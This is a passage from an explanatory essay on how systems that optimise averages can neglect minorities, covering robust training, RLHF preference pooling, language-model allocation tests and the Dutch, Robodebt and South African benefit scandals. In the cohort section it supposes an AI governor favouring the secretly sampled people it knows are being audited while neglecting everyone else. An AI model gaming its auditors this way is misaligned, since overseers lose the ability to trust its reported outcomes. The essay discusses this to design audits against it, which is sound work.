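Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled this process. In each round, the expected number of users from a group is

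next round's users = current users × share who stay + newcomers

As the system's errors for a group rise, a smaller share of that group stays. After each round, the developers retrain the system to minimise average error over the current users.

In one simulation, two groups started with 1,000 users each. In every round, 1,000 newcomers joined each group, and users left in proportion to the error rate. The system started with similarly high accuracy for both groups. Then chance errors left one group slightly smaller. Retraining favoured the larger group, more of the smaller group left, and the next retraining favoured the larger group even more. After 500 rounds, the smaller group had almost vanished from the data, and the system served it badly.

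A group's size settles when as many users leave each round as join. If 1,000 people join each of two groups every round, and users leave when the system is wrong about them, a group for which it is wrong half the time settles at 2,000 users. A group for which it is wrong 1 per cent of the time settles at 100,000. The badly served group then makes up about 2 per cent of the data, although as many of its members try the system as before. The system's average error is below 2 per cent, so its developers would probably think it was doing well.

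Groups that start out equal may not stay equal under a governor that minimises a total. Suppose it wants to place a clinic on the road between two villages to minimise the total distance people travel. If the villages have equal populations, every point on the road gives the same total. If one village has one more resident than the other, the best place is in that village. Some people may then leave the other village, which strengthens the case for keeping the clinic where it is. Hashimoto and colleagues analyse a mathematical equivalent of this problem and show that the equal outcome is unstable whatever one assumes about how readily people leave.

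### Training against the worst reweighting

Their remedy is called *distributionally robust optimisation*. Ordinary training counts every person's error equally. Robust training counts some people's errors more than others', using whichever weighting makes the overall error largest, and tries to make that worst-case error as small as possible. If the system serves some group badly, its members therefore get more weight, even if nobody has recorded who belongs to it.

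The opponent gives each person a weight *w*. The weights must average 1 over everybody, and the average of (w − 1)² can't exceed a limit called the *radius*. In practice, the method ignores people whose errors are below a threshold and squares the amount by which other people's errors exceed it.

In the simulation, robust training kept accuracy for the smaller group at about 80 per cent. Hashimoto and colleagues also built simple autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets, in varying mixtures of African-American and Standard American English. People retyped tweets using these systems, rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using them. The researchers used these answers to simulate what would happen over time. For users typing African-American English, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would stay from 70 to 85 per cent.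 Users typing Standard American English did slightly worse. This is encouraging, though nobody in the experiment left a service, and the researchers assigned the tweets to people instead of recruiting speakers of each dialect.

The mathematical guarantee gets much weaker for small groups. To be sure of covering a group that makes up a share *a* of the population, Hashimoto and colleagues set the radius at

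(1/a − 1)²

The formula gives a radius of 81 for a group that is a tenth of the population and 9,801 for a hundredth, the size of the abandoned block. These radii are larger than necessary, because an opponent who puts all the weight on the group needs only 1/a − 1, which is 9 or 99. But any radius large enough to protect a small group also lets the opponent single out individual mistakes across the population. With a radius of 9,801, a system that is wrong about one person in 9,802 has a worst-case error rate of 100 per cent, because the opponent can put all the weight on the people it got wrong. The guarantee is then empty, since no group's error rate can be higher than that. With a radius of 99, one mistake in a hundred is enough to produce the same result.

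The method can perform better than its guarantee. In the simulation, accuracy for the smaller group was still 75 per cent when that group made up only 1 per cent of the data. But Hashimoto and colleagues considered the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the people it protects may not match any group with a history of mistreatment. It can also treat bad data as if it were a neglected minority, since both produce large errors. Reweighting also cannot restore a group that is no longer in the data.

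*Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) restates the guarantee more simply. In a dataset of 10,000 people, the average error for any group of at least 100 can't exceed the average of the 100 largest errors. The people with those errors needn't have anything in common. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) argues that the worst case may therefore come from distortions in the data unrelated to demographic groups, which makes the bound uninformative about how a system treats those groups. However, a measure that doesn't rely on shared traits could help find persecuted critics, who may have no recorded trait in common, but only if their losses appeared in the data.

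*Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients* (2024) describes an alternative in which a second system learns from people's recorded features which of them the first system serves badly. This makes isolated errors less likely to dominate, but it depends on the neglected people having features in common. Another option is to collect group labels for a small sample and use them to set the strength of the protection. In a test on artificial data, *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (2024) found that robust training could reduce unfairness to a minority even when the system's own decisions changed the population.

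Ordinary fairness rules don't reliably stop people from leaving. Zhang, Tekin and Khalili (2019) showed in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* that some groups can disappear from the data entirely even when a system meets common fairness criteria. They recommend choosing the criterion according to how people respond to decisions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, reports that a system trained to be fair can become unfair after people start using it. A fairness test done before a system launches is therefore weak evidence about how it treats people several years later.

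### Following everyone who was there at the start

A *fixed cohort* is the most direct protection against figures that improve because people drop out of the count. Before the AI governor takes over, an independent body lists everyone in the country, or a random sample of them. Years later it looks for the same people, wherever they are, and reports on all of them. Those who have died, emigrated or gone to prison stay in the denominator.

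The investigators count anyone they can't find as a bad outcome until they learn what happened. Some HIV trials use a similar rule, counting patients who stop attending as treatment failures, so that a drug doesn't look effective just because the sickest patients dropped out. If the last block in the running example vanished, the ordinary average of the remaining people would be 102. Counting the missing people at zero would make the cohort's average 100.98 and its lowest level zero, and would put 1 per cent of the cohort below the poverty line.

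This rule is harsh because people also lose touch for innocent reasons. Suppose the cohort has 10,000 members and investigators can't find 500 of them. Counting all 500 as disasters would make almost any government look terrible. The investigators could instead choose 100 of the 500 at random and search for them thoroughly. If 95 had moved house or gone abroad willingly, three had died of ordinary illnesses, and two were in secret detention, the best estimate would be ten detainees in the cohort, or 10,000 in a country of ten million. The margin of error would run from roughly 1,000 to 35,000. Even 1,000 secret detentions would be a scandal, and no population average would reveal them.

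Even when a death certificate explains why someone is missing from the count, the death is still a failure if the governor let the person die. Investigators therefore have to compare deaths in the cohort with the number expected from earlier death rates for people of the same ages. They also need evidence from outside the governor's own records, such as relatives' accounts.

Emigrants are harder to score. Kanbur and Mukherjee tentatively suggest assigning them a poverty-line income for the years they spend elsewhere, so that those years add nothing to measured poverty. This is sensible for measuring a country's poverty, but it would let a governor drive people out without raising measured poverty. Investigators who can reach emigrants should ask how they are living and why they left.

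A governor that knew who was in a sample could also look after those people and neglect everyone else, so the list has to stay secret. A cohort leaves out children born after it began and people who arrived later, so the independent body needs to start a new one every few years and keep following the old ones.

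## How AI systems trade the average against the worst-off

Most AI systems learn to do well on average, so they can serve a small group badly even if the data include everyone in that group and continue to do so. The robust training that Hashimoto and colleagues tested is an exception. An AI governor built on a system trained for average performance might favour outcomes that suit most people, even if nobody gave it a formula for weighing one person's loss against another's gain. It would also have to divide work, money and medical care among people, and researchers have begun to test how AI systems do this.

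### How one reward absorbs a minority

Developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) to teach language models which answers people like. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a single score, so that the scores predict people's choices as well as possible. Finally, they train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without drifting too far from how it answered before.

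The usual formula for predicting the choices is the *Bradley-Terry model*:

chance of picking A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the reward. Suppose 80 per cent of people always prefer answer A and 20 per cent always prefer B. The best-fitting gap between the two rewards is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The gap would be the same if all people were alike and each picked A four times out of five. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the utility of a "mythical user" who stands in for everybody. The reward model treats a lasting disagreement between two groups as random noise in one person's choices.

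The last stage of training can then nearly eliminate the minority's answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that, in the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(t × r), where r is the answer's reward and t sets how hard the developers push towards high rewards. If A and B start equally likely and t is 1, the trained model gives answer B 20 per cent of the time. If t is 5, the odds against B are 4⁵ to 1, so the model gives it about one time in a thousand, although a fifth of the people wanted it. Many developers also replace mixed choices with the majority's choice before they fit the reward, which treats a split of 51 to 49 as unanimous.

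Pooling can help minorities. With enough data, and no limit on how the reward can vary between answers, the reward model ranks answers by how often they beat a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers A, C, D and the other 40 per cent rank them C, D, A. Answer A beats each rival 60 per cent of the time. But C beats A 40 per cent of the time and D every time, an average of 70 per cent, so C gets the highest reward and the minority gets its first choice. Halpern and colleagues note that this kind of ranking favours compromises over answers that divide people. It helps a minority only if most other people also like the compromise.

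### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved a limit on how well a single reward can serve a group with unusual preferences. They compared what the group gets from ordinary RLHF with what it would get from a model trained for it alone. The group's loss is at least

constant × ε × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the feedback and ε measures how far its preferences stand out from those of other groups. Collecting more feedback in the same proportions doesn't reduce this minimum.

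Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, which is a little strong. When two groups want incompatible answers, no single model can give both groups their favourite, however developers train it. The proof also assumes that rewards are weighted sums of an answer's features. But it shows that more data won't solve the problem, and that the guaranteed loss is larger for groups that supply less of the feedback.

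Their remedy applies maximin, the rule of judging by the worst-off, to groups of users. An algorithm starts with several reward models and assigns each person to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then refits each reward model to the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Nobody has to label the groups. In each round of training the language model, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the model in that group's favour.

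In a small experiment, GPT-2, an early language model, learned to write film reviews using feedback from simulated users. Of these users, 80 per cent wanted positive reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced reviews that were very positive but too long, while the maximin version produced reviews that were positive and short. This was a fairly easy test, because a single review can satisfy both groups.

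A larger experiment used a model with seven billion parameters, and GPT-4 played the users. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the sizes of two groups and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices correctly. The last column below weights their results by group size:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Accuracy over all users |
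|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority ten to one in the training data, the reward model is less accurate than a coin toss for the minority. Yet a developer who tested it on a representative sample of users would find it slightly more accurate than the model trained on equal groups.

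The trained language models showed the same pattern. On one of three datasets, GPT-4 compared their answers with the original model's. After ordinary RLHF with ten majority users for each minority user, the new answers won 55 per cent of the time by the majority's standards but only 45 per cent by the minority's, so the training left the minority worse off. The maximin model won 57.5 and 60 per cent respectively, but it seems to have learned from equal groups. A fairer comparison is ordinary RLHF on equal groups, which won 56 and 52 per cent. Compared with that, maximin raised the second group's win rate by 2 to 8 percentage points across the three datasets, in tests with only 50 prompts.

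A single reward can fail a group for reasons other than the group's size. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated three groups of 20 raters, who wanted concise, detailed and technical answers respectively. A single reward model correctly predicted 56 per cent of one group's choices but only about 40 per cent of the other two groups'. A separate reward model for each group correctly predicted between 64 and 73 per cent. The paper calls the groups a majority and two minorities, but they were the same size, so the failure came from averaging incompatible tastes.

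Sorting people by their choices works only if enough members of each group give feedback. Chakraborty and colleagues trained on 30 users from each of two groups. If they had instead drawn 60 users at random from the running example, there would have been a 55 per cent chance that none came from the abandoned block.

### Does RLHF at least serve the average?

Gölz and colleagues asked whether RLHF even gives users high welfare on average. They measured this by *distortion*, the best achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare the trained system delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. The best possible distortion is 1, and a distortion of 2 means that in the worst case users get half the average welfare they could have had.

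Distortion arises because people's choices show which option they prefer more clearly than how much it matters to them. Suppose an office is choosing a design for its benefit letters. One person in five can read only the large-print design, so it is worth 1 to them and every other design is worth 0. The rest find large print slightly annoying, so it is worth 0 to them and every other design is worth 0.1. People choose between designs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, which multiplies the difference in value by a number β. The higher β is, the more reliably people pick what is better for them. If β is 5, those who need large print pick it 99 per cent of the time, and the others pick it 38 per cent of the time. Overall, large print wins almost exactly half its comparisons.

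The average value of large print is 0.2 and that of any other design is 0.08, but the pooled choices show a tie. If there are a hundred designs and every comparison is a tie, a system that learns from the choices can only pick at random. It will almost always pick a design worth 0.08, so the distortion is about 2.5. The average is lower here because the data don't show how much a minority needs something.

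Gölz and colleagues used populations like this one to prove that, if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when it is 5 and 5.0 when it is 10. A method called *Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this limit. It does without a reward score and looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote of the whole population. RLHF did much worse in their analysis. When the model had to stay close to its original behaviour, as it does in practice, RLHF's distortion could grow exponentially with β.

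*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable result. It traced the exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers that people compare and the answers that the model gives before RLHF. If both come from the same source, and the developers cap extreme rewards, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best any method can guarantee. The loss grows with the mismatch but stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The paper's plain-language summary concludes that diverse preferences alone don't usually make RLHF break down.

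That conclusion is about average welfare and is compatible with what Chakraborty and colleagues found about minorities. If the governor in the running example could have raised everyone to 102, its distortion would be 102/101.08, or 1.009, which is close to perfect. For the people in the abandoned block, the same ratio would be 102/10, or 10.2. If the only alternative had been to leave everyone at 100, the governor's distortion would be exactly 1, because abandoning the block would give the highest average available.

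### A guarantee for every named group

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extended the guarantee from the population to every group on a list. Overlap between groups makes it hard to train a separate system for each one. A young disabled tenant, for example, belongs to at least three groups but can receive only one answer. Treating every combination of groups separately would leave too little data for each.

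Their method keeps a candidate mixture of answers for each group. Each user receives a weighted blend of the candidates for the groups they belong to, and their one comparison updates each of those candidates. With enough data, the distortion limit that Gölz and colleagues established for the whole population holds for every group on the list, measured against the best fixed mixture of answers for that group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the system is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

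This approach offers limited protection to the people an AI governor is most likely to neglect. Someone has to name the groups before training, and the system needs data on who belongs to each, both in training and in use. It can't protect a group that nobody thought to list, and protecting the governor's critics as a group would require giving the governor a record of who they are.

The amount of data needed also grows as a group shrinks. The formula for the error always multiplies the number of comparisons by the group's share of the population, so a group that is 1 per cent of the population needs ten times as many comparisons in total as one that is 10 per cent. Suppose there are 100 named groups and the system is free to choose any of four possible answers. For a group of 1 per cent, guaranteeing with 95 per cent confidence that no fixed answer would beat the system's by more than 10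 percentage points takes about 33 million comparisons, each from a different person. That is over three times the population of the country in the running example. Adding more groups to the list increases the data needed much less, because the number of groups enters the formula only through a logarithm.

The method can do far better than its guarantee. Brodkey and colleagues tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using one simulated comparison per person for training. They followed six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. These were the average distortions for whichever group came off worst:

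| Method | Worst group's distortion |
|---|---|
| Trained for every named group | 1.08 |
| No training, coffees served at random | 1.12 |
| Same method, trained only for the whole population | 1.25 |
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 |

A distortion of 1.28 means that the worst-served group got about 78 per cent of the welfare it could have had, compared with 93 per cent under the new method. Both systems trained for the whole population produced higher average welfare than random serving, but lower welfare for several groups. So a system with the best possible guarantee for average welfare left its worst-served group worse off than no training would have.

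Random serving did much worse in a second study, in which a language model played users with different backgrounds and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue, two of them false. The worst group's distortion was 1.74 under random serving, 1.36 under Nash learning and 1.07 under the new method. Both studies were exploratory, and the researchers chose the coffee groups partly by looking at a tenth of the ratings, which they then set aside. Real neglected groups may be harder to identify.

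### A floor for each person

Another approach sets a floor for individuals, which avoids naming groups. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) estimated the preferences of 2,387 people from their choices between language models' answers. They then calculated how each person would fare under different ways of combining those preferences. The baseline was a model that picks between two answers at random.

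Some people did worse than this baseline under RLHF, and some also did worse under the model with the highest possible total welfare. A floor at the baseline removes these losses by definition, but it lowers average welfare, and a higher floor lowers it further. Most of this reduction is due to a few people whose preferences conflict sharply with everyone else's.

Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the best model that keeps everyone's welfare at or above a floor also maximises a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, with extra weight only for people who would otherwise fall below the floor. A prioritarian has to choose how much priority to give the worse-off, whereas here the height of the floor determines the weights. Raising the floor as far as possible gives maximin.

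These figures are calculated from estimated preferences, and nobody has measured them in a deployed system. They also rest on the assumption that 15 features of an answer capture what people care about. The method requires information about each person's preferences, so it can't set a floor for somebody who never gave feedback.

### When AI designs the rules

Earlier researchers used AI to design economic rules rather than to learn which answers people prefer. In 2020 Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce presented the AI Economist, a system that learned to set income tax. Simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded, built houses, and adjusted how much they worked when taxes changed. The system was trained to maximise productivity multiplied by an equality score based on the Gini coefficient. Its taxes scored 16 per cent higher on this combined measure than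 a well-known tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez.

In 2022 Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind published *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, which used votes instead of the formula. Four people with unequal starting sums decided how much to pay into a common fund, which grew and was then divided among them according to a set of rules. The AI system learned to design rules that would win a majority of votes. Its rules paid more to people who contributed a larger share of their starting sum, and human players preferred them to several standard schemes, including equal shares.

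Voting has an advantage over a fixed formula because the people affected decide what counts as a good result. But a system that needs only a majority gains nothing from satisfying the remaining players, so in a group of four it could win three votes to one with rules that ruined the fourth player.

### Language models that hand out work

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested how language models divide opportunities. Each of 20 models handed out tasks one at a time to 12 recipients, which were smaller language models of varying ability. The tasks were maths problems and factual questions. Receiving a task represented getting paid work, so more tasks meant more welfare. The researchers grouped the tasks so that the same recipients stayed strongest throughout a run, so each model had to choose between giving the work to them and sharing it out.

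They scored each model by

(1 − Gini coefficient of the tasks received) × return

where the return is the number of correct answers divided by their cost, and longer answers cost more. They also scored some simple rules:

| Who handed out the tasks | Fairness (1 − Gini) | Return | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: one of the best performers so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
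| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the highest-scoring model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random assignment | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Only five of the 20 models beat random assignment on the combined score, and all 20 divided the work less equally than random assignment did. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models are strongly utilitarian, favoring the group's output over equality.

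Some of the inequality may also reflect the models' poor judgement about who was good at the work. A system aiming only for output could have earned a return of 122 by choosing the best performers, but no model earned even 70. Grok-4 did worse than the fewest-tasks rule on both fairness and return. Shi and colleagues found that several models, including GPT-5, kept relying on each recipient's initial public rating even when that recipient's results were mediocre. The models also saw only the three most recent rounds of history, which may have put them at a disadvantage against a rule that keeps a running count.

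The combined score is a poor guide to how the worst-off did. A fairness score of 0.25 would result if three of the 12 recipients shared all the work equally and the other nine got none. The rule with that score still had a higher combined score than every model, because its high return made up for the inequality. If 12 recipients have equal shares and an allocator cuts one off, fairness falls from 1 to 11/12, and a rise of just over 9 per cent in the return makes up for it. With 100 recipients, a rise of just over 1 per cent is enough.

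If average well-being replaces the return, the combined score is mathematically the same as Buchak's squared rank weights, under which the governor in the running example passed. The AI Economist's objective also multiplied equality by output, so it had a similar weakness.

The models tested are all out of date, so these rankings are weak evidence about current systems. The recipients were also programs that lose nothing when they get no work. A better test of a governor would report the fewest tasks that any recipient received and include recipients who need more help to do the same work.

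### Dividing treasure and choosing patients

Two studies from 2026 compared language models with people on the same cases. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave models and 150 people the role of one of four pirates who had divided up ten pieces of treasure. They saw what each piece was worth to them and which pieces they had received. Some then said whether their share was acceptable, and others said whether they would swap it for another pirate's.

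The divisions met different standards of fairness. The strictest was *envy-freeness*, under which nobody would prefer another person's share to their own. A weaker standard was the *maximin share*, the most a person could guarantee themselves if they divided the treasure into four piles and received the worst one. The models were more likely than people to accept envy-free shares, but their approval fell sharply under weaker standards. Unlike people, they almost never agreed to a swap that would leave them worse off and another pirate better off.

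This result bears more on whether a governor could ask models, in place of citizens, if a policy is acceptable. It doesn't show how the models would divide treasure among others, because they were judging their own shares. The models matched individual people's answers only 55 to 67 per cent of the time, and the larger ones did no better. When Han and colleagues trained two models further on the human answers, the models mostly learned to give the most common answer, so simulated citizens of this kind would leave out dissenting views.

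In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 19 model configurations to choose between two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs. In an earlier study of human participants, 67.6 per cent gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit, 3.2 per cent gave it to the patient with the habit, and most of the rest left it to chance. Most of the model configurations chose at random nearly every time. Models that reason at length before answering picked the patient without the habit only 9.4 per cent of the time.

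The models and people held patients about equally responsible for their habits (average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5), but the models considered it much more unfair to let that responsibility decide who got the kidney. Hosseini and colleagues don't say which side is right. There is a good case for the models' view, because a lottery gives an unpopular patient an equal chance. On this question, a governor that copied the majority of people would treat a disfavoured minority worse than most of these models did.

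The two patients who needed a kidney were equally ill and would benefit equally, so choosing between them at random did not reduce total welfare. In the job simulation, equal treatment usually meant a lower return. These results don't establish that the models are egalitarian in the first case or utilitarian in the second. Neither study tested how large a gain for the majority would justify a serious loss for a few, which is the choice in the running example.

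Consistency can also be dangerous. Llama-4-Scout, one of the exceptions, almost always gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit. When a hundred doctors each decide for themselves, a patient whom most of them would turn away may still find one who won't, but if a single model this consistent decides every case, the same kind of patient is turned away almost every time.

### The same model with different instructions

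Small changes to a model's instructions can change how it treats people. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of explanation before each choice, its fairness score fell from 0.59 to 0.45, and other models' choices also became less equal. A government that shortened its system's reasoning to save money could therefore unintentionally make the system's decisions less equal.

Instructions can also make models fairer while lowering the return. When Shi and colleagues told ten of the models that high inequality would bring penalties, the average fairness score rose by 0.08 and the return fell by about 6 points. Presenting fairness as a value in its own right raised the score by only 0.02. The effect of the threat varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4's fairness score rose by 0.23, and o3's rose by 0.02.

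The preference for a lottery between patients was more stable. It persisted when Hosseini and colleagues reworded the random option as flipping a coin or leaving it to chance, and it also appeared in cases of lung cancer and hip replacement. But details about the patients still affected the choice. Models that answered without extended reasoning passed over the patient with the harmful habit 37.4 per cent of the time if that patient had known the risks, and 12.6 per cent of the time if the patient could not have known them.

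A test result therefore applies to a model together with its instructions and the information it receives, so an auditor would have to repeat the test whenever any of these changed. To check for harm on the scale of the running example, the test would need at least 100 recipients, including one who costs far more to help than the others. A system that abandoned that recipient would have shown a serious fault before it governed anyone. Passing would be weaker evidence than failing, because the test puts that recipient on the system's list, and a real government's list may leave that person out.

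## Automated benefit systems that harmed a minority, and how it came to light

Governments in the Netherlands, Australia and South Africa have used automated systems to help decide who receives a benefit or who must repay one. These systems denied money to people who were entitled to it while the official figures looked good. The Australian and South African systems did little more than compare records, so they are better evidence about automated government decisions than about modern AI. But courts and inquiries have reconstructed what happened in unusual detail, including who noticed the harm and how long it took anyone to act.

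### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare. The tax office pays it in advance and settles the account later. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials examined the ones with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials were not told why an application had scored highly.

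The score determined only whom to check, and the recovery rules caused most of the harm. If parents couldn't document all their childcare costs, or hadn't paid a small part of their own contribution, the tax office demanded the whole year's benefit back. A mistake over a few hundred euros could become a debt of more than ten thousand.

The government had expanded its fraud checks after a benefit fraud scandal in 2013, and it expected the checks to recover enough money to cover their cost. By that measure, recovering €10,000 from a confused family was as good as recovering it from a criminal. Most parents who claimed the benefit had no trouble with it. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims (about 0.2 per cent of the population). Parents with foreign backgrounds were heavily overrepresented among them.

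The strict recoveries began before the risk model was introduced and continued until 2019. Some 300 families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven and lost their benefits in 2014 were the first to draw attention. Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, pursued the case for years. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the tax office's treatment of these parents and called for compensation. A tax office lawyer reached a similar conclusion in a memo that year, but the public didn't learn of it until 2020.

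Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding documents, as did journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws. When parents asked for their own files in 2019, some received many pages of blacked-out text. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

The courts were slow to help. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing recoveries until October 2019.

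### Robodebt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used Robodebt to look for people who had been overpaid social security. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, describes the method. The government took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each one. Anyone whose figures didn't match had to explain the difference. If they didn't, the government declared a debt, which it could take from their later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

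Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Mia is out of work for half the year and claims the benefit. She earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other half and claims nothing.

| | 13 fortnights out of work | 13 fortnights in work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $0 | $2,000 |
| Benefit received | $500 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
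| Benefit due on averaged earnings | $50 | not claimed |

Every payment to Mia was correct. But the government averages her yearly income across all the fortnights, which keeps the total right but makes every fortnightly figure wrong. She appears to have earned $1,000 a fortnight while claiming, so the government concludes that it overpaid her by $450 thirteen times and bills her $5,850.

Someone who really earned $1,000 every fortnight would get no false bill, but almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford found this by analysing government data for the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. Students were especially exposed to false bills because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, Whiteford explained on Austaxpolicy,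 a tax policy blog. People had to disprove the debt themselves, but Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that some couldn't answer the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. The agency's files were supposed to flag vulnerable people, but the flags often lapsed.

The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. It went on to claim at least $1.763 billion unlawfully from about 433,000 people, and it collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Each false debt therefore looked like progress towards the target. Spread over some 25 million Australians, the money collected comes to about $30 a head in more than four years, far too little to show in average income. (Some of the 433,000 did owe something when officials recalculated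 their debts properly, so this isn't a count of people who owed nothing.)

In 431 cases, some as early as 2016, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal were not satisfied that debts based on averaging were accurate, while 114 decisions accepted the method, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. But the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions on social security, so people won their cases in private. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish the significant ones.

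The government's own lawyers had also warned as early as 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following year did not mention averaging and stated falsely that the way of assessing income would stay the same. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet it continued for almost three more years. In November 2019 the government conceded a test case that Victoria Legal Aid had brought for one recipient, Deanna Amato, and stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone.

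Much of the evidence was still hidden when a class action settled in 2021 for about $112 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later used its legal powers to obtain more than 958,000 documents, and it heard 115 witnesses. Many of the documents it made public had not been available to the people who settled, and they supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. That claim never went to trial, but in June 2026 Beach approved a further settlement of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million for compensation.

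### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

In May 2020 South Africa introduced a monthly grant, now R370 (about $23), for adults with little or no income. Since April 2022 people have had to apply online, and automated checks have compared each applicant's details with government databases and bank records. In January 2025 the High Court struck down several of the grant's rules and found that both the database check and the bank check excluded people who qualified (Twala, 2025, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*).

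The databases were out of date, so a person who had stopped studying could still appear on the student aid list and be refused the grant. The bank check treated every deposit as income, so an applicant who received R700 to buy medicine for a neighbour would exceed the monthly limit of R624. People could appeal only online and could not submit new evidence.

National Treasury defended the scheme by pointing out that it had never exceeded its budget, and that nobody had gone without because the money ran out. Twala replied that the money had lasted because the barriers kept eligible people away. The figures for the month when the online-only rule took effect show how a common indicator can miss this:

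| | March 2022 | April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 15.8 million | 8.1 million |
| Approvals | 10.9 million | 5.6 million |
| Approval rate | 69% | 69% |

An official watching the approval rate would have seen no change, although the number of people approved had almost halved. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the fall in recipients to the digital process. That is probably too simple, because the same regulations also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350. (A court settlement later raised it to R624.)

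Nobody knows exactly how many people the system wrongly excluded. The government estimated that 18.3 million people qualified. In March 2023, 14 million applied and 8.3 million were approved. If the estimate is right, at least 10 million eligible people, more than half the total, went without the grant, including at least 4.3 million who never applied. Even among approved applicants, between 10 and 15 per cent received no payment each month.

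The government had evidence of wrongful refusals long before the judgment. An October 2021 report by a university research unit and a Treasury team estimated that the checks then in use wrongly rejected 35 per cent of eligible claimants, about 4.5 million people. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the case to court with affidavits from 79 applicants. The agency that runs the grant did not answer these individual accounts, and it had called the bank check a "blunt instrument" in its own reports.

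The government appealed, arguing at the hearing on 25 August 2026 that the High Court's order could cost up to R139 billion a year. The judges asked whether kiosks and other help were enough for people without phones or internet access (GroundUp, *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal had still not ruled by 25 November, when about 8 million people were receiving the grant (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The court may well reject Twala's finding that officials deliberately used the checks to save money, since Treasury says the checks were meant to prevent fraud. But both sides had accepted in the High Court that the databases were unreliable.

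### Who noticed, and which figures could have helped

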